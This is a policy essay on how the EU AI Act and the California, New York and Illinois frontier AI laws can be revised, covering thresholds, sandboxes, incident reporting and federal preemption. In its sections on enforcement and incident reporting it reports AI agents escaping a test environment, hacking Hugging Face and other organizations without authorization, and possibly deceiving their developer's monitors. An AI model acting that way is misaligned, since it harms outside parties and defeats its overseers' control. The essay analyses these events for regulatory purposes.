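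The annual reviews don't cover the compute threshold, which is the number in the Act that goes out of date fastest, so it has no fixed review date before 2029. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations when the Act entered into force would take about 4 × 10²³ by 2029.

The Act has no sunset clause. The Commission's power to amend the threshold expires after five years, but it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either would have to object by about the start of May 2029, three months before the first full review is due.

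Supervised tests in sandboxes are supposed to provide some of the evidence that reviews need by showing regulators which rules are unclear or needlessly strict. Eguiluz and colleagues relied on sandboxes when they defended the Act as a way out of Collingridge's dilemma. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, likewise calls the Act an answer to the dilemma but doubts that companies will find the sandboxes attractive.

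Taking part in a regulatory sandbox is voluntary, and participants may worry about confidentiality. The regulator can't relax the rules during the test, and a company that finishes gets no presumption that its product complies, though it can get one by following official technical standards. The Act protects participants from fines if they follow the agreed plan in good faith, which is a real benefit for a small company. Ahern also warns that national sandboxes may interpret the Act differently, so companies could choose the most lenient one.

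Britain's financial regulator opened the first sandbox for financial technology in 2016. Ahern cites some evidence that these programs were associated with more venture investment, but little research on their effectiveness. Sandboxes take a lot of staff time and help only the few companies admitted.

Moving the sandbox deadline to August 2027 could help a little. Under the original schedule, the sandboxes would have opened on the day the main high-risk duties began, too late for anyone to learn much from them beforehand. The new schedule leaves four months between the two. But the sandboxes are mainly for high-risk systems, so they will provide little evidence about whether 10²⁵ is the right threshold.

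### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025), the Commission planned to monitor models in the meantime through alerts from independent scientists. But the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) dates the appointment of the 60-member scientific panel to June 1, 2026, so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten months of the 12-month gap.

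The Commission also had to rely on companies' goodwill. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. A company can now face a fine just for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation of its model.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists other new sources of information. Employees of AI companies can report violations securely, and businesses that build products on another developer's model can complain about that developer through a separate channel. Like incident reports, these sources are unlikely to show that the law is too strict.

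Officials also need time to use what they receive. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* describes how few people in the AI Office were working on AI safety shortly before enforcement began. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within the EU of the pace and resources of enforcement. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the office but doesn't specify an amount.

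The first known use of the new powers came after OpenAI's agents escaped. Their victims included Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations that summer. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

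Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on October 14 that the office had asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It also asked whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. Five days earlier, the scientific panel had held a special meeting on loss of control and on AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

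OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the Commission. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to a spokesperson, the Commission had so far only requested information and was "currently assessing the replies". The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. It may also hesitate for political reasons, because President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July under another law.

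The powers have already been useful, since the Commission obtained answers within about two months after the voluntary documents proved inadequate. But the replies are not public, so outsiders can't yet tell whether they contain anything the companies had not already disclosed.

### The dispute over the research exemption

The Commission may not have the power to punish either company for the incidents. Under Article 2, the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

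The Act can be read either way on whether Article 55 applies before a model is sold. The article requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use, and the mention of development would mean little if the duty began only at sale. But Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still in research, so a developer can argue that Article 55 doesn't cover them yet.

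The answer could also differ from model to model. According to The Next Web, one of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship. A company would struggle to describe a model it was already selling in the EU as a research project.

The exemption comes from a style of law designed for physical products. Regulators can usually wait until the manufacturer sells a product such as a toaster, because it can't harm the public while it is still in the factory. But an AI agent with internet access can harm people before anyone buys it. The 2021 draft's reliance on intended purposes was a similar flaw, but legislators could still fix it in committee.

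Correcting the research exemption would be harder now. The Commission can't change it with a delegated act, so if courts side with the companies, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act again. If that amendment moved as fast as the Omnibus, it would take about eight months from the Commission's proposal.

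## How far the California, New York and Illinois laws can be revised

California, New York and Illinois share a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Unlike the European Commission, which can change the EU's threshold without a new law, no official in these states can change theirs, so updating it in all three would take three separate bills. But a mistaken state law would do less lasting damage, because these laws mainly require published plans and reports from a few rich companies.

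The laws' most serious flaw so far is in what they require companies to report. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from two companies hacked outside organizations. Under the states' shared definition of a "critical safety incident", the companies probably had no duty to report the hacks to the state.

### The power California removed from SB 53

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, requires these companies to publish and follow a safety framework (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must also regularly send summaries to the state of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

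An earlier version of California's law would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered. By September 5, 2025, legislators had replaced that power with an annual report from the Department of Technology. The department can recommend new definitions, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing six days later, lists this among 13 changes that answered opponents' concerns. The amended bill also dropped outside audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Some kinds of incident now counted only if they caused actual harm. The committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had appeared only the week before.

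There is a fair case against letting the Attorney General change SB 53's threshold, because he also brings the lawsuits under the law and would have been deciding whom he could sue. But legislators could have given that power, with limits, to the Department of Technology. The governor's working group, whose recommendations the bill was supposed to carry out, had wanted officials to be able to change the threshold.

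The change makes updates slower. The department's first report is due by January 1, 2027. If legislators pass a bill that year, it will normally take effect in January 2028, as SB 53 took effect the January after Newsom signed it. So even a prompt correction would take effect about a year after the report, while an EU delegated act can pass in three months.

The department's instructions may be a bigger problem than the delay. The Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". But it told the department to keep the definition of a frontier model aimed at the most advanced models. As training runs grow, that will usually mean raising the threshold, which moves the law further from the smaller models in the finding. The law doesn't make anyone responsible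 for deciding when those models pose such a risk.

The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether outsiders can verify this, and whether the definition matches any federal one. These criteria are sensible, but they favor a simple numerical threshold over a more complicated test of what a model can do.

### What survived in New York

Published accounts of New York's RAISE Act conflict because the state rewrote it after passing it. When Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she complained that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on March 27, 2026. They repealed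 the original article and replaced it with one modeled on SB 53.

New York's amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no longer requires an annual independent audit. A December summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, still lists one. In a law firm memo from the following summer, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) also mix up the versions, writing that New York covers only models with more than $100 million in computing costs and sets its casualty threshold at 100 people. The amended act has no cost test, and its casualty threshold is more than 50 people, as in the other two states.

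The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that New York's original bill banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Besides dropping audits, the amendments removed that ban, which was an actual safety standard, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

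The power to write rules survived. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt regulations to carry out the act, and can consider additional reporting and publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority", which is fair for rulemaking but overstates the office's enforcement power, because only the Attorney General can sue for the large penalties. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a basic statement about its ownership and contacts, or for not correcting a false one.

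If companies' reports leave out something important, New York's office can require it without waiting for the legislature. This is the most useful power that officials in any of the three states have to correct their law, though the act doesn't let the office change the compute threshold. Large developers also have to pay the office's operating costs, which should help it hire people who can understand the reports.

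### Audits in Illinois

The final text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets the property damage threshold for a catastrophe at $1 billion, the same as in California and New York. Press accounts have given inconsistent figures for this threshold.

The main Illinois addition is an annual outside audit, which Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm, describes as having "no analog in California or New York law". The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must get access to unredacted documents. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

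The auditor checks whether a company has followed the law, including its own safety framework. A company that promised very little in its framework could therefore pass easily. But an auditor may find failures the company would not have reported, and the published report has to explain any serious departure from the rules.

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for AI safety. The act gives the state's emergency management agency no general power to write rules, so it can't fill this gap by regulation, as New York's office might.

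### The five tests

| Test | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | The Legislature | The legislature; a state office can add reporting duties | The legislature |
| Is there a review or expiry date? | Annual report on three definitions, first due by January 1, 2027; no sunset clause | Annual report with any recommended updates, from January 1, 2028; no sunset clause | Annual report with any recommended updates, first due by January 1, 2029; no sunset clause |
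| What information does it produce? | Frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | Frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports within 72 hours | Frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, audits |
| What changed before it took effect? | Loss of the Attorney General's power and of audits | Near-total replacement in March 2026 | A deadline moved from 2027 to 2028 |
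| What does it prevent later? | Local rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks | No ban on local rules | Local regulation of frontier models |

None of the three laws requires a license or blocks the release of a model, so repealing them would restore almost every option that companies had before. Writing a framework also costs little for a company with $500 million in revenue.

Two of the three states ban local rules, which removes a few options. For example, San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, can't try a stricter rule on catastrophic risk. State legislators had asked Congress to let them experiment, but these two states didn't give their own cities the same freedom. The loss is probably minor, because few cities have the expertise to regulate frontier models.

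The laws are worse at showing whether they are too strict. None calls for companies to report what they spend on compliance or which products they gave up. Officials in New York and Illinois may recommend any change to the law, including a looser rule, while California's annual report is limited to the definitions of who and what the law covers.

Officials in each state can, without a vote, let companies follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. In California and New York this covers only incident reporting, but in Illinois it can cover the entire act if the federal rule also requires equivalent audits. California's emergency services office must withdraw its approval if the federal rule no longer meets the standard, so a weakened federal rule would not automatically weaken the state's.

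### Whether companies had to report the 2026 breaches

The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Only California's law was in force when that attack and Anthropic's breaches happened, but all three states define a critical safety incident in nearly the same words.

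| Event that a developer must report | Whether the breaches fit |
|---|---|
| Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | No, since no injuries are known |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm | No, since there is no sign of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | No, since OpenAI lost control but no injuries are known |
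| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable for OpenAI, doubtful for Anthropic |

The rule on deception doesn't apply to a test designed to provoke that behavior. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test that was supposed to make them hack, not deceive OpenAI, so the exception probably wouldn't excuse the company. It is less clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply found a hole in the test environment. The complaint calls the environment "flawed and exploitable" and accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped in the preceding weeks, which sounds more like a hole than deception. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the agents hid what they were doing from OpenAI's monitors.

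Anthropic's breaches could qualify only on the same ground. Breaking into somebody else's system does not by itself deceive Anthropic.

So OpenAI probably did not have to report the most alarming AI incident of the year, and Anthropic almost certainly had no duty to report its own. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* likewise reports that the attack triggered no disclosure rule. Legislators narrowed SB 53's list of incidents in 2025, less than a year before the law's first serious test. The earlier list might well have covered a loss of control that injured nobody.

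A broader definition would not have been enough to ensure prompt reporting. OpenAI said it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly can legally report an incident more than 15 days after it happened.

In August, OpenAI asked California to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, pointed out that the request came after the company's own incidents had shown how well AI could hack. OpenAI had an obvious interest in looking responsible by then, but the proposal fits the problem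 well.

New York might be able to fix part of the problem without a new law. Its office can't redefine a critical safety incident, but its power to require additional reports isn't limited to critical incidents. Once the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the office could try to make companies report any unauthorized access by their models to outside systems. A company might challenge that requirement in court as going beyond the act.

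### What SB 53 revealed in its first year

The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as the Legislature acknowledged in its findings, so the published frameworks were less of a gain than they might seem. SB 53 added the threat of a fine for a large developer that breaks its own framework.

The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without extra safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, and the main dispute was whether the framework was ambiguous about when those safeguards applied. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had sponsored SB 53, wrote on X that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me", Fortune (2026) reported. The Attorney General's office told the magazine that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state".

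Outsiders could at least argue about this because OpenAI had published the framework. But the case also showed a weakness in letting companies write their own standards, since a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one. According to Fortune, Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the law set a very low bar because a company can pick its own safety plan and mainly has to be honest about following it.

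Companies can also change these standards faster than any official can. Under SB 53, a large developer may alter its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This flexibility lets a company respond at once when it discovers a new danger, but the company can just as easily weaken a promise that has become inconvenient.

California's response to the Hugging Face attack was much more forceful. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office sued OpenAI in mid-November, accusing it of having "misled and endangered the public" (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states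 separately demanded information from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

The caption of the California complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both far older than SB 53. The unfair competition law also lets the state sue over violations of other statutes, so SB 53 could still matter in the case. But the penalty for a violation of SB 53 alone is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the $500 million yearly revenue threshold for a "large" developer, while the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly revenue.

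The lawsuit supports Adam Thierer's argument that existing law already covers many harms from AI. However, the state sued only after the attack, whereas SB 53 was meant to warn officials about dangerous models before they hurt anyone. The public has learned about the attack only from OpenAI's disclosures, the press and the lawsuit. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from public records requests.

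California's first summaries are due in January 2027. The state's emergency services office must give the Legislature anonymized, combined information about critical incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. If companies followed the definition of a critical incident strictly, the first incident report could list none, even though AI agents hacked several outside organizations that year. Officials may also send legislators individual reports, so lawmakers who want details can ask for them.

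### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado shows how much a state can change an AI law before it takes effect. After failing once to fix the state's 2024 act on AI discrimination, legislators delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026. On April 27, a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the act while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sought a longer-lasting order (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

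Governor Polis signed a replacement on May 14, weeks before the deadline, so the 2024 act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law starts on January 1, 2027, and covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions. It still gives consumers certain rights and requires some transparency, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). But companies no longer have to carry out impact assessments.

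Colorado Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the state's new AI law, called the 2024 act it replaced "pretty aggressive" and said, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

Colorado replaced a broad AI law within two years, before most companies had to comply, which should reassure people who fear that early laws become permanent. Amba Kak and others who had defended the original law can object that the state learned nothing from it. No company had filed an impact assessment under the act, so legislators had no evidence of whether the assessments would have caught discrimination or wasted time. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concern about overregulation, which led the state to create a bipartisan committee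 that recommended the new approach. The law firm cites the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own rules as signs of that concern.

*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, stresses that the bill also delayed the law again. Coloradans will have waited more than two and a half years after the first law for any protection, and enforcement can't begin until the state's attorney general issues rules.

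California and New York also softened their frontier AI laws before the laws took effect. These revisions are good evidence that states can loosen an AI law quickly when companies and the federal government push for it. They provide little evidence about whether states can tighten one, and the early-window argument depends on states being able to do both.

### Learning or copying

The three frontier laws use what Davis Wright Tremaine calls "the same core regulatory template". Their definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk match almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the safety frameworks in California and New York as identical, which is nearly right, but New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each of the ten topics.

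Some of the differences between the laws suggest that later states learned from earlier ones. New York shortened California's reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, made developers pay for oversight, and widened the review its officials carry out. Illinois kept all three improvements and added audits. A company that already complies in one state can comply in the others fairly cheaply, which weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

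But the later states could not have learned much from how SB 53 worked in practice. Hochul signed New York's amendments less than three months after California's law took effect, and Illinois passed its bill two months after that. Neither had seen an annual report from California. They copied the definition of a critical safety incident before anyone had tested it, so all three states now have the same gap.

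The laws' shared wording could make that gap harder to fix. New York rewrote its law largely to match California's, so if a legislator there proposes a broader definition, opponents will object that it would make the two laws inconsistent. Companies that have built one compliance program for all three states will also have a reason to resist. Jonathan Iwry's worry that modest standards might become the long-term norm seems reasonable.

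So far, though, there is little sign that companies will oppose all changes to the template. OpenAI wants to widen SB 53, and in September it backed four more California bills, including ones on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. The report Newsom published in November recommends much stronger powers. Corrections can also spread quickly between states that share a template, since New York adopted California's text within six months of its becoming law.

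California's 2027 session will be a good test of whether states can revise these laws. The gap in the definition is easy to understand, the company responsible for the worst incident has asked the state to close it, and the Department of Technology's first report will arrive as the session begins. If California still can't widen the definition, it will be hard to argue that states can correct more difficult mistakes.

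## Whether overriding state laws would keep options open

California may not get to decide alone whether to fix SB 53. Five federal proposals that became public between June and October 2026 would override at least some state AI laws. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, most of them would replace state duties on frontier developers with federal ones. Congress had passed none of them by early December, and any bill it hasn't passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

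Supporters of an override say that one national rule is easier to update than fifty, and that a sunset clause would keep the override temporary. Opponents say that lawmakers need the states as a place to try out rules, and that temporary overrides tend to be renewed.

### The proposals

| Proposal | State laws overridden | Duration | Replacement | Who could update it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Laws on developing AI models | Three years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, licensed verifiers | Congress; Commerce Department for standards and key definitions |
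| White House offer, June | State AI regulation | Three years | Laws on children's online safety, AI copies of people, and age checks | Congress |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No expiry in the sponsors' summary | Similar duties, plus emergency orders against dangerous models | Congress; Commerce for standards, but it can only raise the thresholds |
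| Senate draft, September | State AI laws, scope unsettled | Unsettled | Duty of care and a power to block models | Unsettled |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Some state laws, in wording Anthropic promised to rewrite | Unsettled | Outside evaluation, and a power to block models through a court | Unsettled |

Jay Obernolte defended the 2025 moratorium in the House and Lori Trahan attacked it, but they released the Great American AI Act together in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the act would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but not laws on the use of AI. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, justifies the three-year limit as a way to force Congress "to remain engaged". The override would expire after three years but the new federal duties would not,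 so states could then add to the federal rules.

Trahan's staff described the California, New York and Illinois laws as "federalized" rather than preempted. Roll Call found no such distinction in the bill, and the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the override could reach all three laws. Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, thought Congress should not pass the draft as written but called a version with a narrower override and somewhat stronger federal powers "an excellent first step".

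The sponsors moved in that direction in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would override state law on only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists what states would keep, including laws that protect minors, laws of general application, and rules for the people and businesses that use AI. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June override, now backs the bill, according to Trahan's office. However, the summary contains no expiry date, so the sponsors seem to have replaced a broad temporary override with a narrow one that lasts until Congress repeals it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on July 23 and lists no further action by early September.

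The White House offered a different bargain. In March it had argued that states should not regulate AI development at all because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. By June it was offering to support three online safety measures in return for a three-year block on state AI regulation, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. The measures were the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over AI copies of their voice and likeness, and a national age-verification rule. Marsha Blackburn, who had defeated the 2025 moratorium partly because Congress hadn't passed the Kids Online Safety Act, was writing the text. The trade makes political sense, but it would replace frontier AI laws with online safety laws. If a state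 lost its incident reports, no federal reports would replace them. The deal also depends on a children's bill that was still stalled in mid-November.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar spent September negotiating a bill with a duty of care requiring companies to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the government could block a model it judged unsafe and that the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected senators to introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported disputes over how far it should go, but still thought it was the bill most likely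 to lead to action that year. It had no public text as of September 14.

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic conceded that the wording of the draft's override of state laws was "not precise enough". A month later, Dario Amodei wrote that states should be free to pass stronger safety rules in most areas, which suggests the company had moved toward a narrower override.

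### What the FRONTIER Act would fix and freeze

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the easiest of these proposals to judge because it is a full bill, and in several ways it improves on the state laws it would displace. It defines a loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it had lost control. A single federal law would close a gap that California, New York and Illinois would otherwise have to close one by one.

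The penalties are also heavier, at up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, and state attorneys general could sue to collect them. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether their safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws sets a standard like that. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill still overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

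Much of this would also be easy to update. A new under secretary of commerce would write the minimum requirements for companies' safety plans, review them at least once a year and change them when necessary. The under secretary could make the federal rule stricter without a vote in Congress, while making California's or Illinois's law stricter requires a vote in the state's legislature.

The under secretary could raise the thresholds for compute (10²⁶ operations), revenue and spending, but could not lower them. The bill instructs the under secretary to take better algorithms and hardware into account, but better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations could help somebody make a pathogen in 2029, only Congress could bring it under the law.

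States might be able to regulate models below the threshold, since those aren't frontier models and the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that comes from a frontier model. But the list of subjects that states can't regulate refers to any "AI model", so a court would have to decide.

California's plans for emergency shutdowns might survive too. The June draft would probably have blocked them as regulation of AI development, but they are not among the three subjects that the FRONTIER Act closes to the states. The bill lets federal officials restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through its own emergency orders. That rule doesn't apply to state officials, but a developer would no doubt argue that Congress meant to keep the states out as well.

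### One rule or fifty

The sponsors defended the bill with an early-window argument. "The window to get AI policy right is closing," said Scott Peters, a California Democrat, in a statement published by Jay Obernolte's office. The statement also criticized a patchwork of fifty state laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the June draft would turn today's floor for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call. A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling prevents them from passing stricter laws.

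Whether one federal law is easier to correct than several state laws depends on whether the correction adds a requirement or removes one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress has a 20% chance of making any given correction in a year, and that California, New York and Illinois each have a 30% chance, independently of one another. If the laws fail to require an important report, a company will have to write it once any one state requires it, and the chance of that happening within a year is about 66%. If the laws require a useless report, all three states have to drop the requirement, and the chance of that is about 3%.

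| Correction needed | States free to act | Federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Add a missing duty | 1 − 0.7³ = 66% | 20% |
| Remove a useless duty | 0.3³ = 2.7% | 20% |

Leaving states free to regulate makes it easier to tighten the rules and harder to loosen them, though the gap in difficulty would be smaller in practice because states copy one another. This gives people who mainly fear overregulation a good reason to want a single federal rule. Those who think the early window is closing and worry that the rules are too weak have a good reason to let states keep regulating.

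The FRONTIER Act is evidence that states are useful for trying things out. Its compute threshold, definition of a catastrophe, 72-hour deadline and annual audits all resemble provisions that one or more of the three states had already adopted, so Congress had less to invent. But only California's law was in force by then, so Congress was mostly borrowing the text of the state laws rather than learning from how they had worked in practice.

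### The temporary ban on internet taxes

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 is the usual example of a temporary override that never ended. Congress barred states for three years from taxing internet access, or from taxing online sales in ways that singled them out, though states that already taxed access could continue. The act also created a commission to study the subject, so it was the kind of learning period Adam Thierer wanted for AI. In 2000 the commission reported without the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations.

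Expiry dates gave Congress repeated chances to reconsider the ban, and each time it kept it. Congress renewed the ban in 2001, 2004 and 2007, and several more times in 2014 and 2015, before making it permanent in 2016. The 2004 renewal was retroactive, because the ban had lapsed from November 2003 to December 2004. The exemption for states with older taxes ended in 2020.

AI companies would also have the money and the motive to lobby for a renewal. But the tax ban was unusually easy to renew, because letting it lapse might have added a tax to every household's internet bill, and few politicians wanted to defend that to voters. If an override of state frontier AI laws lapsed, most voters wouldn't notice, and some would welcome it.

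The tax ban also didn't replace state taxes with a federal one, so it resembles the White House's offer more than the FRONTIER Act. It may have become permanent because it worked well. Its history shows that a sunset clause does little to prevent renewal, but it can't show that renewal was a mistake.

### Cigarette warnings

Cigarette labeling is a better comparison for a federal disclosure law. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule requiring health warnings on packs and in advertisements, and New York passed its own labeling law the next year. Congress replaced both in 1965 with a mild warning on packs only. It barred states and federal agencies from requiring anything else on the pack and, until July 1, 1969, from requiring health warnings in advertisements.

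The 1969 deadline forced Congress to revisit the law, as Trahan's staff hope a sunset clause would. As it approached, the trade commission revived its plan for warnings in advertisements, the Federal Communications Commission proposed to ban cigarette commercials on radio and television, and the California Senate voted to ban all cigarette advertising. Congress responded by banning the commercials from January 1971 and strengthening the warning on packs. It probably wouldn't have acted so soon if the restrictions on regulators had been permanent from the start.

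But the same law permanently barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds. In 2001 the Supreme Court relied on that provision to strike down Massachusetts's limits on outdoor cigarette advertisements near schools and playgrounds. Congress gave the states back part of their power only in 2009. Meanwhile, Congress revised the national warning on packs only once between 1970 and 2009, in 1984.

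The comparison with tobacco is imperfect. Frontier developers are much younger than the tobacco companies were in 1965, and some of them want stricter rules. The cigarette law also stopped both the expert agency and the states from setting requirements, while the FRONTIER Act would create an official whose job includes updating its requirements. This is an improvement if the official is willing to use the power, but a president who dislikes AI rules could appoint someone who never does. The states could not then make up for the inaction on subjects where the Act overrides their laws.

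### The features that decide the matter

A federal floor, which states could add to, would settle most of this argument. Congress could correct the gap in the definition of an incident everywhere at once, and California could still act if Congress missed the next gap. Companies would face some variation among states, but the three existing laws are so alike that the burden has been small so far.

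If Congress does override state laws, the scope of the override matters more than its length. A state would have more room to respond to a surprise under a permanent override of three subjects than under a three-year override of everything to do with developing AI. Three years is long compared with the period Amodei's warning covers, which is the next 6 to 12 months.

An override could also leave a gap if it began before the federal duties did. The FRONTIER Act would give companies a year after enactment to publish their safety plans, and the Commerce Department 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports. If an override took effect immediately, companies could spend six months with nobody to report an incident to. Congress can avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

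An expiry date is worth having, but the cigarette and internet tax laws suggest it works only when somebody is ready to act once it arrives. The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders offers a better approach. A final order against a dangerous model lapses after 90 days unless the commerce secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time. Congress could similarly let the override continue only if an independent body, such as the Government Accountability Office, finds that the federal rules are still at least as protective as the state laws they replaced. California already applies a similar test to federal substitutes for its incident reports.
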